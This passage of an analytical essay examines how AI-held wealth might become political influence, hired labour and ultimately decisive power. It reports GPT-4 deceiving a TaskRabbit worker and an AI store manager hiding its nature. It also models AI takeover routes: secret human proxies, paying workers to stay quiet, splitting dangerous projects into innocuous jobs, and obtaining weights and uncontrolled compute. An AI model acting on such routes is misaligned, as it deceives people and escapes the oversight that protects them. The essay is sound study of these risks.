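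By October 20, AI-linked groups had spent $78.5 million on federal candidates. About 74% of it went into primaries, which is consistent with the experiments' findings. Leading the Future thought it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Public opinion was also a reason to avoid the general election. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) quotes an Intercept analysis that found only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Earlier in the year, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to advertise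 on subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity without mentioning AI.

An AI system with money could use the same trick, and would have even more reason to, because if voters dislike advertisements paid for by the owners of AI companies, they would presumably dislike ones paid for by an AI. American law forbids anyone to make a contribution in another person's name, so a human proxy who passed on the system's money would commit a crime. A company could give more safely, and some non-profits can run advertisements on political issues without disclosing their donors.

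But secrecy makes the money less useful. Much of a donor's power comes from politicians knowing who helped them and who might fund their opponent next time. A secret donor can help a friendly candidate win but can't easily ask for anything afterwards. Even a donor who gives openly may not get the policies they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

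Heavy spending also provokes opposition. The campaign against Bores mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. An AI's money might work best supporting something human donors already want, because nobody would look for an AI behind it. But those donors would probably pay for much of it anyway.

A patient holder could keep up this kind of spending from investment returns alone. A $1 billion fund earning 4% a year produces $80 million in each two-year election cycle, more than either AI network spent in 2026. Spending that much would make the holder one of the larger single-issue spenders in American politics, though far behind Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of his money supported Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly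 all the statewide races.

### Whether money or skill is scarcer

An AI system could also try to persuade people itself, which may work better than buying advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

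The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of this training, the debaters were still about 4 points behind the AI.

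The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

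In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control conversation, while talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Persuasive skill has become cheap. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. An AI model writes fewer than 2,000 words in that time, which costs a few cents at the leading companies' prices. Nearly all the cost of the conversation is now the participant's time, which came to £2.80 for 14 minutes at about £12 an hour. At that rate, £2.8 million would pay for a million conversations. People who don't sign up for paid surveys would probably cost more, if they agreed to talk at all.

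Fundraising on these terms also loses money. Ten minutes of a participant's time cost about £2, and the AI raised an extra 21 pence. Gifts were capped at £1, and nobody knows how well a model would do at asking for £1,000.

The effects also wear off. When the researchers surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. A holder that wanted to change opinion for years would have to keep paying for people's attention. The experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

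An AI system's skill at persuasion would give it little advantage if its opponents could hire an equally persuasive model. The side that reached more people would then tend to win. Attention is scarcer than skill, and money can buy some of it. Phone networks and social media companies limit how much it can buy by checking accounts and removing fake ones, and they may do so more strictly as models improve. Money would matter least to a system that already had an audience through its work.

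Voters' distrust of the AI industry may not protect them from AI persuasion. In research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They add that much persuasion takes place between people who know each other, and a model that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than a friend.

### Owning firms

Money spent on a political campaign is gone by election day, but a company can be resold. Owning one may also give the buyer more direct influence. The owner of a newspaper chooses the editor, and the owner of a social network can change what millions of people see. Jeff Bezos paid $250 million for the *Washington Post*, which a billion-dollar fund could afford. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cost $44 billion and took about six months.

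A small shareholder can sometimes gain a lot of influence by persuading larger shareholders to vote with it. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the twelve seats on its board after convincing the big pension and index funds that the company needed a better plan for the energy transition. This took skill more than money, so the approach may suit an AI system. But the funds agreed because they thought the change would make their shares more valuable. They would be much less likely to support a change that benefited only an AI shareholder.

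Most of the firms that matter most for AI are too expensive or too well protected for an AI system to buy. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta without owning most of the shares, so no one can take it over without his consent. Private AI developers can usually choose who buys their shares. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares normally has to disclose the stake and identify who controls the buyer, so a large secret stake would require someone to lie to the regulator.

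Owners who use a firm for their own purposes can also damage it. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Washington Post*, ended its practice of endorsing presidential candidates, and more than 250,000 readers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions within days. An AI system that used a business to gain influence would likewise lose some of the returns that let its wealth grow.

### What an AI system needs people for

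An AI system most obviously needs people for physical work, such as moving machines or replacing a failed chip. It also needs someone with a legal identity to pass customer checks, sign leases and permit applications, and usually hold the account used for payments.

The San Francisco shop that Andon Labs' agent Luna manages has needed all of these. Luna did much of the hiring itself. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, within five minutes of starting it had made profiles on three job sites, written a job description and uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to prove the business existed. It interviewed candidates by phone, offered jobs to about half of them and eventually hired two. It also hired painters, after first selecting Afghanistan as their location.

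SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease and helped with permits, which Luna, the AI agent managing the store, found difficult. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs is also the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. Luna could therefore choose the staff but not employ them itself, and applicants had a real company to trust.

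Luna's first dismissal of a worker, in August 2026, depended even more on humans. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a worker who was late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before and forgotten it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

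Fortune (2026) reports a second case, in which the AI manager of Andon Labs' Stockholm café advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers without human help. Both AI managers relied on a company's name and legal standing, which a system acting for itself would lack.

Online marketplaces may remove some of the obstacles to AI systems hiring people. RentAHuman lets AI agents search for workers by skill, place and hourly rate, book them, and pay through an escrow account that releases the money when the task is done. Workers' profiles include cryptocurrency addresses, so a client might not need a bank. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined the site on February 20, 2026 and found 303 public listings, while the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". One listing can offer places to many workers, which may explain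 some of the difference.

People can also post on the site through an ordinary web page, so a listing there may not come from an AI. Agents that do post may be working for human owners and spending their owners' money. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found both automated use and abuse, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which warns against drawing general conclusions from an early study of a single site. This evidence doesn't establish that an AI system has hired anyone there with its own money.

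### Workers who know and workers who don't

A hired worker can cheat, quit or report the employer. An AI employer is easier to cheat in some ways, because it can't visit the site and may have only a photograph as proof that the job was done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that checking such evidence without spying on workers is still an open problem.

We can estimate what it would cost to keep workers quiet. Suppose each worker in a secret scheme gets extra pay of s dollars a year, and the first to report it gets a reward of R dollars. The worker discounts the future at a rate r and expects someone else to expose the scheme at a yearly rate h, which would end the payments. The extra pay is then worth s/(r + h) today. A worker who cares only about money stays silent if this exceeds the reward, so the employer must pay at least

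s = R × (r + h)

Even well-paid people sometimes talk, out of conscience or carelessness or after a quarrel. If each of n workers does so at a rate p, then h is p × (n − 1), and the scheme costs

n × R × [r + p(n − 1)]

a year on top of ordinary wages. The table uses a reward of $1 million, a discount rate of 10% and a 1% yearly rate of talking.

| Workers who know | Extra pay for each, per year | Total extra pay, per year | Chance of a year without a leak |
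|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $190,000 | $1.9 million | 90% |
| 100 | $1.09 million | $109 million | 37% |
| 1,000 | $10.1 million | $10.1 billion | under 0.01% |

The total cost rises much faster than the number of workers because each added worker makes the others less sure that the payments will last. Dividing a thousand workers into a hundred groups that don't know of each other would cut the cost to $190 million a year, provided that exposing one group didn't expose the others. The formula also applies to theft, with R as the balance in an account that a human proxy holds. If there is no risk of exposure, a purely selfish proxy paid an extra $1,000 a month can be trusted with at most $120,000.

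The 1% rate is only a guess. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated from three exposed scandals, including the American government's mass surveillance programme, that the rate could be as low as four in a million per person per year. At that rate a thousand workers would cost about $104 million instead of $10.1 billion. But many of the people Grimes counted worked for their own government and may have thought they were doing right. Strangers hired by an AI system to help it against other humans would surely be more likely to talk. Some might still be loyal without extra pay if they admired the system or shared its aims.

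Workers who don't know who they are working for have much less to report. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI, with researchers carrying out some of the steps for it. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

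Luna also didn't tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The two people it hired found out and took the jobs anyway. Workers may care little that their boss is an AI if a human company backs their wages and the work is legal.

Human criminals have used unwitting helpers for crimes as serious as murder. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were making a prank video. An AI system could similarly divide a dangerous project into small jobs that each look harmless. It would be less vulnerable than human plotters to a planner defecting, because its copies could do all the planning and leave only the physical work to people.

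A proxy who provides a legal identity usually has to know more. North Korea's government has placed thousands of its programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. It needs Americans to receive the programmers' work laptops and keep them running, so that the programmers appear to be in the United States. One woman in Arizona did this from her home for about three years. Her operation got the programmers jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in about $17 million before investigators closed it. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

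A remote AI worker without papers would need the same services. The case shows that someone will provide them, and that the arrangement can last for years and earn millions. But investigators found more than 90 laptops in her house, and a larger scheme would have needed many more such houses.

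## When wealth would amount to decisive power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Decisive power has much the same meaning here. It is enough power to prevail over all likely opposition combined, whether or not the holder uses it. An AI system that could defeat every government but was content to pursue a harmless goal would have decisive power, and people would be safe only while it stayed content.

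A large share of the world's wealth is not enough for decisive power. In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe. But an actor much weaker than all its opponents combined may still win if they never join forces.

Market power, meaning control over the price or supply of a product, is not enough either. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It would like to sell them to Chinese customers, but the Dutch government won't let it.

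A veto lets its holder block decisions but not impose them. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, any member of Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel its decisions by objecting. Members used this power often, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country between them. But a veto could still be very useful to an AI system with growing wealth, because blocking any tax or confiscation aimed at it would give it time to acquire other kinds of power.

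### Wealth as a claim on others

Most wealth is a claim that somebody else has to honour. A bank deposit is a promise by the bank, and a share is worth something because courts make companies respect shareholders' rights. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half of the total. Russia kept the gold in its own vaults, but even with thousands of nuclear weapons it couldn't get the frozen money back, because that money consisted of entries in other countries' books.

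Until the holder of a fortune can defend its assets itself, it depends on courts and states to do so. If every bank, court and government stopped honouring its claims at once, an AI system with $1 billion in shares and some rented servers would lose everything within a day, and might stop running. One that controlled its own power stations, chip factories and weapons might lose very little. An AI system is especially dependent because it can't run without a computer and electricity, while a person who loses a fortune can survive without it.

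### The argument in five steps

For AI-held wealth to grow into decisive power, five things would have to be true:

1. AI-held wealth grows faster than everyone else's for long enough to become a large part of the total.
2. Its holders can convert it into compute, influence, labour and eventually force.
3. States don't tax, freeze or seize it in time.
4. The holders act together.
5. They can then defeat all likely opposition.

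If each of these five steps had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 3% chance of being right. If each had an 80% chance, the argument would have about a 33% chance. So the argument can fail even if every step looks fairly plausible. But success at one step may help with another, as when a holder uses influence to keep states from taxing it.

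Compute is easy to buy, political influence is hard to buy, and force is harder still. Governments don't usually let private owners keep armies, and hired soldiers may refuse to fight their own country. An AI system would have to start by growing its holdings, and the closest detailed analysis of such growth is about countries.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the piece speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

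Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years. Davidson thinks growth would keep speeding up once AI and robots could do all kinds of work, because a country could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. His simplest model is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one and the gap in growth rates keeps widening.

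Suppose an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. One country has 60% of world output and starts growing at 5% a year, while the rest of the world has 40% and starts at 3.3%. If they don't trade, the leading country's share reaches 67% after ten years, 75% after 15 and 92% after 19. Its output would become infinite in the twentieth year under this formula, so some physical limit would have to slow its growth before then. Most of the increase in its share comes in the last few years, when everyone else would have little time to respond.

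By the same formula, an AI system that had a thousandth of the world's output and cut itself off would grow about a thousand times more slowly than everyone else. It would do far better by trading, but then its growth would also help its trading partners.

A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade freely and so grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take its share past half. He points to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

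Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could expand chip production on its own. But if the break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. It could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

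Davidson is more worried by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. He expects American AI systems to direct workers in existing factories in Germany, for example, so many of the new robots would be built there and would go on to build others there. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. He thinks this would take an unusually coordinated effort, perhaps by a bloc of democracies extending today's controls on chip exports, or by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

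A commenter on the LessWrong version, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks copying would be much less of a problem if AI systems in a data centre did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get in. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Those are large provisos, because a small nation about to overtake everyone would give its neighbours a good reason to do both.

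Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which is closer to the case of an AI system holding wealth. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. He estimates the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

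Davidson initially doubted this, because he expected that soon after AI matched human abilities, each doubling would take about a year. At that pace the company would have less than $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that much faster doubling was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first.

He deliberately leaves out the possibility that others would use force to stop the leader. This simplification is reasonable for a country, which has its own army and courts and keeps most of its wealth on its own land. It is much less reasonable for a company or an AI system, whose trillion dollars' worth of robots would stand on land that some government controls.

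### Whether states would act in time

Governments have dealt before with rich owners that never die. Medieval English monasteries received gifts of land and had no heirs to divide it among, so their holdings grew. In 1279 a statute forbade people to give them more land without the king's permission. By the 1530s they still had perhaps a quarter of England's farmland, and their leading abbots sat in the House of Lords. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed all of the roughly 800 monasteries and took their property. Some 30,000 people joined a revolt in the north, but it failed.

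In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. His company, Yukos, produced about a fifth of the country's oil, and he gave money to opposition parties. That October, armed officers arrested him on his plane. The state claimed more than $20 billion in back taxes and auctioned the company's main production unit, which ended up with a state oil firm. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, but Russia refused to pay. Khodorkovsky's attempt to turn his wealth into influence probably made the seizure more likely.

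The best example on the other side is the East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600 to trade in Asia. It used its trading profits to build an army. In 1757, at Plassey, about 3,000 of its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army was many times larger, after the company had conspired with his bankers and his general. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. By the 1850s it had more than 200,000 soldiers and governed most of India. The Indian states might have defeated it by uniting, but it often allied with one against another.

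However, the British government took all of this away. After the company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, Parliament lent it money and began to supervise it. Later laws ended its trading monopolies, and in 1858, after a great rebellion in India, an Act of Parliament transferred its army and territory to the Crown. The company had something close to decisive power in India, but its directors lived in Britain and its officers were British subjects, so its army could not protect it from Parliament.

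If an AI system's weights and computers were all in one country, that country's government could shut the system down regardless of what it owned abroad. The system would be safer with copies in many countries, because several governments would have to cooperate to shut it down, and one of them might prefer to host it in return for taxes.

How long the growth takes also matters. The table shows the chance that a $1 billion fund would reach a tenth of the world's wealth before any government confiscated it, assuming the chance of confiscation is the same every year.

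| Yearly chance of confiscation | 5% excess growth (220 years) | 20% (55 years) | 100% (11 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 58% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.001% | 6% | 57% |
| 10% | practically none | 0.3% | 31% |

A patient holder with a small advantage is therefore unlikely to accumulate a decisive share of wealth, because it would need to stay almost perfectly safe for two centuries. States could also stop its share from growing, without confiscating anything, by charging a yearly wealth tax equal to its excess growth rate.

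The yearly chance would change as the wealth grew. A small amount might go unnoticed, especially behind human proxies, but a fund with a tenth of the world's wealth would be impossible to miss. By then, seizing it might harm too many people who depended on it. Parliament rescued the East India Company partly because too many people, including the government, relied on its money. A country whose hospitals, power grid and army ran on services from AI-owned firms might tolerate a lot before closing them.

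### Whether AI owners would respect human property

Suppose states don't act in time and AI systems come to own most of the world. Assadi told Filan that he expects AI systems to own that much anyway if AI is ever built, because AI workers will earn more than people and invest what they earn. He thinks people could be fairly safe even then.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states have enough votes to change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. They may care about Alaskans, but he thinks they mainly hold back for fear that any state could be next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so there would soon be less for anyone to buy. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property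 alone, even if people no longer did any useful work.

His main historical example is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy of seizing factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that the populations of Moscow and Petrograd fell by almost 60%. Some of this damage surely came from the civil war fought at the same time. War Communism also involved a state taking property from nearly everyone, while the worry is that AI owners would take it from one group.

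The English monasteries fit that worry better, and they are a difficult case for Assadi. Henry VIII sold more than half of their land within about a decade. Many buyers were nobles and gentry, who then had a strong interest in keeping the monks from getting it back. Other landowners didn't conclude that they would be next, and English farming didn't collapse. Expropriation may do little harm to other owners' confidence if the victims are a clearly marked group that those owners don't expect to join.

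Assadi accepts that his argument depends on three conditions. Progress in AI must be gradual, so that AI systems spend years working and investing under human law before they could do without it. There must be many AI systems of differing abilities, because a single system that surpassed everyone could seize property without alarming other owners like itself. And AI systems must not be so good at coordinating that they could divide up human property while trusting each other completely. He doubts they will coordinate this well, since even very rational agents hide information from each other and struggle to commit to future promises. Neural networks are too hard to interpret for two systems to prove their intentions by exchanging code.

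These conditions may fail together. If copies of one developer's model did most of the world's work, they might agree on almost everything, and the many AI owners would then act almost as a single owner.

Filan suggested that AI owners could take property only from those who produce nothing. People would lose theirs, while weaker AI systems, which still produce something, would keep theirs. Assadi replied that a system useful today will one day be obsolete too, so it won't want a rule that lets others take the property of the useless. Even if the strongest systems did 60% of the work and never expected to become obsolete, the systems doing the other 40% might go on strike or demand higher wages.

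Filan pointed out that AI systems would also gain more from conquest than people do. Americans who took Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves, but an AI system that took a rival's computers could immediately run more copies of itself on them. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so the rival could threaten to destroy them before they were taken. This threat would protect weaker AI systems better than it would protect people, unless people controlled computers that the stronger systems needed.

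They also argued about how humans treat animals. Humans kill pigs without worrying that this sets a bad example for future AI systems. Assadi thinks the comparison is weak because animals can't make or keep agreements. He says Amazon understands far more about business than a man selling ice cream on a beach and still doesn't rob him. But Amazon operates under a government that would punish it for robbery, so the example is less reassuring about a world in which the stronger party also controls the police.

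Filan's most worrying objection may be that a single AI system could set off a wider seizure of human property. He imagined that each system might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and suggested that AI systems might police each other to protect the arrangement they all rely on.

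Davidson describes a similar fear among countries. If 51 people out of 100, with equal shares of the economy, formed a trading bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. But he thinks a shared ideology could reassure the members that nobody would break away, and a single country's government could forbid its regions to do so. A group of AI systems with the same goals might have both kinds of reassurance.

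Assadi mostly argues against total expropriation, and his argument is compatible with a lot of partial expropriation. He told Filan that Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans was economically rational, though he didn't claim it was just. Jefferson wanted them to give up most of their land in half-forced sales and farm the rest by modern methods. An AI majority might treat people the same way. Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a single system or well-coordinated group very quickly surpassing everyone.

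Under his proposal, AI owners who valued secure property would be less likely to unite against people, but governments that respected AI property would also be less likely to confiscate it in time. People would have given up some of their ability to stop the AI owners and would be relying on those owners' interest in preserving the property system.

Even a united group of AI owners would still have to win any conflict. Weaker groups often inflict heavy losses on stronger ones, as most insurgencies do, and data centres and power lines are easy targets. Governments would also have their own AI systems. The outcome would depend partly on whether those systems stayed loyal and on how many soldiers, police and engineers were still human.

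### A peaceful decline

People could lose control of the future without any AI system defeating them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Suppose that people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1%, and that human wealth grows at 3% a year while AI-held wealth grows at 26%. After 30 years, people are about two and a half times as rich as before but own only about a fifth of the total. Their share has fallen without any theft, and by most ordinary measures they are doing very well.

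Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, thinks such a future could be good. In a comment on the forum post that announced Kulveit's paper, he compared people to the aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats stayed rich because the new wealth didn't come at their expense, and most other people gained. AI systems might also deserve moral consideration in their own right. A comment on another essay, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares AI systems to children, whom we allow to grow up and take over the future. Barnett's view covers only peaceful change, and he wouldn't accept AI systems taking everyone's property or making the planet uninhabitable.

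The aristocrats' fates varied. British lords lost their veto over legislation in 1911 and many sold their estates, but their families generally kept their lives and some money. Russian nobles lost their land without compensation a few years later. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws a less comforting lesson from the English landowners. He says on Wiblin's podcast that they mostly missed out on the new wealth, even though they had the land and the political connections and could see what was happening.

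Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the decline would stay peaceful. States treat people fairly well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. A government that got its revenue from AI systems would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil money, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people. A government that goes too far also has to worry that its soldiers and police will refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that worry. People would then have legal rights to their remaining property but little means of enforcing them.

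Norway is a partial counterexample. Its government gets much of its income from oil, yet the country is still one of the most democratic in the world. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive once the state depends less on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the oil industry, the courts and the army, and there is no example yet of a state that needs its citizens for none of these.

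Governments could slow the decline by taxing AI-held wealth and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would also make people dependent on the state. The state would gain power over people by supporting them, and they would have less of the influence that comes from funding it. The tax would solve the economic problem only while the state continued to act in people's interests.

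A relative decline in wealth could also leave people with less, in absolute terms, of things whose supply is fixed, such as land. If owners bid for land in proportion to their wealth, the people in the example could have bought 99% of it at the start but only a fifth 30 years later. They would have more of everything that machines could produce cheaply, but might be unable to afford enough space or energy. The severity of the shortage would depend on how much land and energy the AI systems tried to buy.

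*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits gradual scenarios with covering politics, culture, law and the military as well as the economy, but criticises them for leaving out important mechanisms. The criticism seems fair when applied to the step from relative to absolute disempowerment. People who still had votes, most of the army and a fifth of the world's wealth would have many chances to reverse the trend, and gradual scenarios need a reason why they would miss all of them. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that competition between companies and between countries would put whoever tried first at a disadvantage. A country that taxed its AI owners heavily or kept humans in charge of its army might fall behind one that didn't, so each government could see the danger and still wait for the others to act.

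## What holdings add to the access AI systems already have

If companies and governments hand more and more of their work to AI systems for fear of falling behind, those systems may not need money of their own to take control. A system that runs a power company's computers can already turn off the power. Whether paying it makes matters worse depends on how much the pay adds to what it could do anyway. That is its added capability:

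added capability = P(seizes power | access and holdings) − P(seizes power | access alone)

Both probabilities assume that the system tries. Pay may also change whether it tries, which is a separate matter.

Suppose one system would succeed 2% of the time with only its deployment access, and 2.1% of the time if it also had its savings. Its added capability is 0.1 percentage points. If another system's savings raise its chance from one in a million to one in ten thousand, they make it a hundred times more dangerous, but its added capability is only about 0.01 points. For someone deciding whether to pay these systems, the difference in probability matters more than the ratio because it measures how much danger the payment creates.

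### Wine for the generals

In their paper for Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill argue that small payments to AI systems, such as 10 cents a day, would add very little to the systems' power. They expect people to put AI systems in positions of power anyway, by letting them manage firms, counsel heads of state, govern institutions and take over much of the work that people do now. They compare paying the systems to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine doesn't much improve their chances in a coup, though it may make them less inclined to attempt one.

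The comparison works partly because a general can't easily use wine to equip a regiment. Money has more uses, so the argument holds only while the sums stay small, as Thornley and MacAskill intend.

The argument also rests on the unstated premise that the systems receiving the money are the ones that already have access. The dictator in the story gives wine to his generals. If he gave it to his prisoners instead, one of them might trade a case to a guard for a key. Money might similarly help an AI system gain access it lacks.

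Some of Thornley and MacAskill's proposals would pay systems with little access. These proposals would offer a system a large payment to reveal that it is misaligned, after which the developer could run fewer copies of it and keep it for safety research. Such a system would have more money than an ordinary wage-earner but much less power at work. A system whose pay sits in escrow for years may likewise have no job by the time it can spend the money.

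If money merely substitutes for access, it is dangerous mainly in the hands of systems without access. A dollar's worth of processor time means little to a system that already uses thousands of dollars' worth. But if money supplies something that a system's job doesn't, a system with a lot of access may gain more from it than a system with almost none.

The table shows this with invented numbers. It assumes that a bid for power needs four things, that the system gets each one independently, and that the bid fails if any is missing. A real attempt would need much more.

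| What the system needs | Research agent, access alone | Research agent with $5,000 | Chatbot, access alone | Chatbot with $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of its weights | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Computers its developer doesn't control | 60% | 70% | 5% | 70% |
| A person to act for it | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Enough time before anyone notices | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.0001% | 0.0056% |

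The money makes the chatbot 56 times more likely to succeed and the research agent less than five times more likely. But it adds 2.2 points to the research agent's capability, about 400 times what it adds to the chatbot's. The research agent already had a good chance of getting its weights and some computers, and mostly lacked a person, whom it can now hire. The chatbot can hire the same person, but it still has almost no chance of getting its weights.

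The $5,000 would add much less if the research agent's job already let it hire people, as Andon Labs lets Luna do. So how much capability a payment adds depends more on whether it lets the system do something it couldn't already do than on the payment's size relative to the system's existing access.

### How much access AI systems have

AI systems don't yet govern institutions, and the ones that run small shops mostly lose money. AI systems have far more access inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

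According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time that August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

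These are Anthropic's own figures, and there is no standard method for producing them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The 26% could therefore be off by a fair amount, though a rise from under 1% in six months is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

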